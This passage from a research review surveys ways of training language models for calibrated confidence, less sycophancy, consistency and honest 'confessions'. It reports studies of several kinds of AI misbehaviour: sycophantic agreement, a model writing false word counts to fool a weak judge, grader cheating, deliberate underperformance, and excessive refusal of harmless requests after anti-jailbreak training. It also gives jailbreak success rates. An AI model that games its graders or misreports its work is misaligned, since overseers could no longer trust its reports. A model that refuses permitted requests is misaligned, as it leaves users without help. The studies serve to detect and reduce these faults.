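A 70% forecast that a team will win can't be marked right or wrong like an answer to a mathematics problem. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model estimated each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model based on the result of each game failed. Singh and colleagues attribute this failure to the randomness of single results, and also found that training on these results corrupted the model's reasoning.

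Random outcomes can lead standard GRPO to favor overconfident forecasts. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning. A forecast of 90% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 70% whenever the team wins, but the 70% forecast scores better on average because the gap between their scores is much larger when the team loses. Standard GRPO removes this difference in size by dividing by the spread of rewards in each group. If a group contains just these two forecasts, the better one always counts as +1 and the other as −1, so training favors the 90% forecast, which gets the +1 in 70% of games.

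Singh and colleagues instead scored each forecast against how often teams had won from similar positions in the past, and did not apply the training signal to the reasoning. The resulting model was as well calibrated as the betting market when it gave its forecast without reasoning first. This method needs many similar past cases, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that estimating win rates from a limited number of them adds noise.

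Single results can work as a reward, however. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and scored each forecast against what happened. They left out the division by the spread to keep the scoring rule's incentives intact. ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier score and to 0.043 with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is safe here because the model's whole answer is a forecast for an event someone else chose, so it can't switch to an event it is sure about. Their model was also much larger than Singh and colleagues', and the questions differed, so the division may explain only part of the disagreement.

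### Questions without an answer key

All of these rewards need something to check the answer against, and the model learns to predict the outcome of that check. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer word for word. A model that can answer correctly but is unlikely to match the reference wording should therefore state low confidence to score well, even though this misleads users.

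Many questions people ask a chat assistant have no reference answer. Leng and colleagues' calibrated reward models don't need reference answers, but they inherit the raters' mistakes. Chen and colleagues' reward, designed for long answers, checks each claim by web search, which helps with facts but not with advice about a quarrel.

The test questions also didn't include users who suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one, so the results don't show whether a model trained with RLCR would keep an answer it is 90% sure of when someone pushes back. A developer could add such conversations to the training, since the answers can still be checked. For prompts without checkable answers, developers still rely on a judge, as Ettinger and colleagues did in Olmo 3's RLVR stage, and any bias in that judge's preferences re-enters the reward.

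## What would an objective need to improve all of them together?

Most of the corrections so far target one failure each. If a single internal mechanism produced all these failures, correcting one would probably reduce the others. For example, a model trained not to endorse false claims would also flatter less and express appropriate confidence. Several groups have looked for such a mechanism.

### Does fixing one property fix the others?

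Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic agreement, agreement with a user who is right, and lavish praise of the user. They represented each behavior as a direction in the model's activations, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of 0.99) but almost unrelated by layer 25 (0.07), while the direction for praise stayed separate throughout. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the rates of the other two by only about 1 point.

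This experiment induced sycophancy in a model that almost never agreed with the false claims in the test, so it doesn't show that sycophancy can be removed as cleanly. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which a sycophancy direction also suppressed agreement with users who were right. But tests of behavior suggest that sycophancy may be several separate problems. *PARROT* (2025) reports that assistants' scores on the four parts of the Syco-bench benchmark, which include taking sides and accepting delusions, correlate with one another at less than 0.3.

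Truthfulness and sycophancy also look partly separate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about the world, worked well on other kinds but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies (an AUROC of about 0.55). Transfer was better before post-training, which lowered it from 0.74 to 0.62 for Llama 70B. A probe trained on every kind of example did work, so detecting sycophancy this way requires training on examples of it.

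*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found more overlap by looking at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Across twelve open models, a median of 67% of the most important heads for judging a user's false belief were also among the most important for judging a false statement on its own. The two findings are compatible because the same heads can write different information for different tasks. Silencing the shared heads in a small Gemma model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed factual accuracy. DPO against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in one model and 46% in another but left the shared signal in place. Training can apparently change whether a model acts on an error it recognizes without changing how it recognizes the error.

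There is less evidence on whether sycophancy and calibration move together. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 more for confident language. Despite the title, calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The model had resisted the planted answers before training, so the training may have been too weak. The calibration test also used ordinary exam questions with no user opinion, so it couldn't show whether calibration worsens when a user pushes for a false answer.

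### When a model stops accepting corrections

A model can score perfectly on most sycophancy tests by never changing its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* measured how often models adopted an answer that contradicted their own when it came from the user or from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. The suggested answer was correct on half the questions, so these aren't rates of sycophancy, and Opus 5 ignored many useful corrections. System prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

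Training has a similar side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with DPO to keep correct answers when a user objected. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B then abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often. But when it started with a wrong answer and was given a note with the relevant evidence, it corrected itself 53.7 points less often. Adding examples of justified corrections to the training fixed this case. The model still abandoned correct answers 26.4 points less often, and it used evidence slightly more often than before. However, the combined training failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset.

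*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' correct suggestions. The paper's method, which also trains the model's reasoning, raised this to between 64.8% and 79.6%. But each user only suggested an answer with "I think the answer is" and added "I am not sure". A mistaken user could say the same thing, so a high acceptance rate isn't always good.

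How much a model should change its confidence in response to a user's opinion depends on how informative that opinion is. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance, B 20% and everything else 10%, and the user suggests B. If users are three times as likely to suggest B when it is true as when it is false, the chances become 50% for A, 43% for B and 7% for the rest. The model should still answer A, but with much less confidence. A test that records only whether the answer changed would not detect this drop in confidence.

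*Room to Reconsider* found that the balance between giving in to objections and self-correction also depends on the test format, specifically how much the model may write before answering. If the model has room to reason, even an objection with no new information can prompt it to usefully recheck its answer.

### Truth and confidence in the reward

An objective that improves all four properties must include a signal that depends on whether the answer is true. Without that signal, training can teach a model to persuade its judges, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The preferred answers must also be within the model's knowledge, as the FLAME experiments showed.

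Rewarding correctness alone encourages guessing, so the objective also needs to penalize misplaced confidence. The best evidence for such a penalty comes from RLCR, which improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Where there is no answer key, CDPO can achieve a similar effect with preference labels, but less reliably.

### Answers that don't follow the user's opinion

Rewarding a model for truth can still leave it sycophantic if the training prompts never include a user with an opinion. In an early remedy, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues added user opinions to benchmark questions with known answers. The opinions were independent of the truth, and the models were fine-tuned to give the correct answer regardless. This method requires an answer key. When Ma, Zou and colleagues tried similar fine-tuning, it also made models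 less responsive to evidence in some cases.

Consistency training needs no answer key. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a clean question and a "wrapped" version in which the user says they prefer a particular wrong answer. They tested two ways to make the model treat both versions alike:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, records the model's answer to the clean question and fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the wrapped one.
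- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations. It minimizes the average squared distance between the activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one, over all layers and the tokens that both prompts end with.

Before any training with ACT, copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt raised the rate at which it avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. This gave good reason to expect that training towards those activations would help.

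They also tried SFT on old answers from GPT-3.5, and DPO with the model's answer to the clean question as the chosen answer and its answer to the wrapped question as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU questions.

| | Before | SFT on old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
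| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

BCT helped every model and changed accuracy on the ordinary questions by no more than about 2 points. SFT on old answers cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, which shows why the answers should come from the current model. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

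The user's stated preference was wrong in every training pair and every sycophancy test, so a model that had learned to reject users' stated preferences would also do well. Irpan and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models still accepted valid corrections, and they didn't measure calibration. The method also preserves the model's answer to the clean question, even when that answer is wrong.

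Consistency training can even increase sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied ACT and BCT to models they had deliberately made sycophantic. On average, sycophancy rose by 18.8 percentage points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, though the BCT result was inconsistent across runs. They explain that the models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, so training reinforced that behavior. They recommend reducing sycophancy before using consistency training.

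### Honest reports with their own reward

If one reward covers everything, a model that has taken a shortcut gets more reward by hiding it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit to cheating without losing any of that reward.

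In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehavior.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. When a task required sentences of exact lengths, the model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

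Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one is more likely to be rewarded as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the trick it used.

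The argument is weaker for a confession that reports no problem, since checking it can be as hard as checking the original answer. Most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and a model can't report an error it hasn't detected. Confessions may also be less effective for sycophancy than for cheating. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confessions often did worse than one that read the model's reasoning.

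Barak and colleagues report that training made the model more likely to identify its misbehavior as a failure, although results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. The experiments were small. Confessions also reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it, so a user who gets a sycophantic answer benefits only if someone reads the confession and acts on it.

### A reward for being useful

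The objective also needs a term for helpfulness, because a model can avoid errors by saying very little or, like Chen and colleagues' most accurate model, by stating true but irrelevant facts. Irpan and colleagues also found a loss of helpfulness when they used BCT against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but on one test the model answered only 73.1% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, down from 98.1%.

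### One combined reward, as an illustration

The following reward is an invented example, not a tested method:

R = c − (q − c)² − λs + μh

The first two terms are the RLCR reward, with c for correctness and q for stated confidence. The term s is 1 if the user states an opinion without evidence and the model's answer differs from the one it gives when the user states no opinion. The term h is a judge's rating of helpfulness from 0 to 1. A separate reward for an honest report applies only to the report.

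Suppose a user makes a mistaken claim about an obscure date. On questions like this, the model's answer is right 70% of the time and the user's 20%. Let λ be 0.5 and μ be 0.2, and let the judge score agreement 0.9, a correction stated with certainty 0.6, and a hedged correction 0.5.

| Answer | Reward on this question | Average on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, with 100% confidence | −1.32 | −0.92 |
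| Corrects the user, with 100% confidence | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| Corrects the user, with 70% confidence | 1.01 | 0.59 |

On this one question, the model earns slightly more by expressing certainty because its answer happens to be right. On average, it earns more by expressing confidence that matches its accuracy, because certainty is penalized heavily on the 30% of questions it gets wrong. A developer therefore can't judge such a reward from a few examples.

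If the model agrees and then admits in its report that it gave in without evidence, it earns the honesty reward but keeps its score of −1.32 for the answer. Lowering that score further for the admission would create an incentive to deny giving in.

### Choosing the weights

In this example, increasing the weight on helpfulness, μ, damages calibration long before it makes the model agree. The certain correction earns the most on average once μ exceeds 0.9, and agreement does so only once μ exceeds 5. A developer who checks only for sycophancy would miss the damage to calibration when μ is between 0.9 and 5.

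The penalty for changing an answer can also be too high. Suppose users are right about some subject 70% of the time and the model is right only 20% of the time. Leaving helpfulness aside, agreeing with 70% confidence scores 0.49 − 0.5 = −0.01 on average after the 0.5 penalty, while giving the model's own answer with 20% confidence scores 0.04. The model would learn to reject good advice. Where answers can be checked, the correctness term already penalizes false agreement, so a much smaller λ, or none, would be safer.

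The right weights depend on how much accuracy or helpfulness a developer will give up for each improvement, so no formula can supply them. Irpan and colleagues chose their training settings by the harmonic mean of two scores, such as sycophancy avoidance and accuracy, which favors models that do reasonably well on both. They note that this choice partly explains Gemini's excessive refusals, since other settings gave smaller safety gains with less harm. A developer can instead set a limit and then maximize helpfulness within it. Shapira and colleagues set such a limit by using the smallest agreement penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising.

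### Where nobody can check the answer

Without an answer key, the first two terms of the combined reward drop out. Agreeing then earns −0.32, correcting with certainty earns 0.12, and correcting with 70% confidence earns 0.10. The reward still discourages agreement, but nothing in it favors calibrated confidence, and the certain correction scores higher only because the judge rates hedged answers lower. Agreement also becomes the highest-scoring response at a much lower μ, about 1.7.

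A developer could compare stated confidence with semantic confidence instead, though preference training may already have inflated semantic confidence. For long answers, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers still lack agreed definitions of confidence and correctness. Consistency training and confessions remain usable because neither requires the true answer. They can make a model more consistent and more open about what it did, but they can't identify a false belief it has always held.

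### Has anyone trained all the terms together?

None of these experiments did so, or measured all four properties in the same model. The RLCR tests didn't include users with opinions, and neither the consistency experiments nor OpenAI's confession results included calibration. Large developers combine many rewards and may have tried something similar, but their published results don't separate the effects.

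For a useful test, researchers would train one SFT model with the full reward, then repeat the training from the same SFT model with each term removed in turn. The test questions would need to include cases where the user is right or offers evidence, as well as cases where the user is wrong. Researchers would also need to report AUROC alongside ECE and check both short and long answers for errors.
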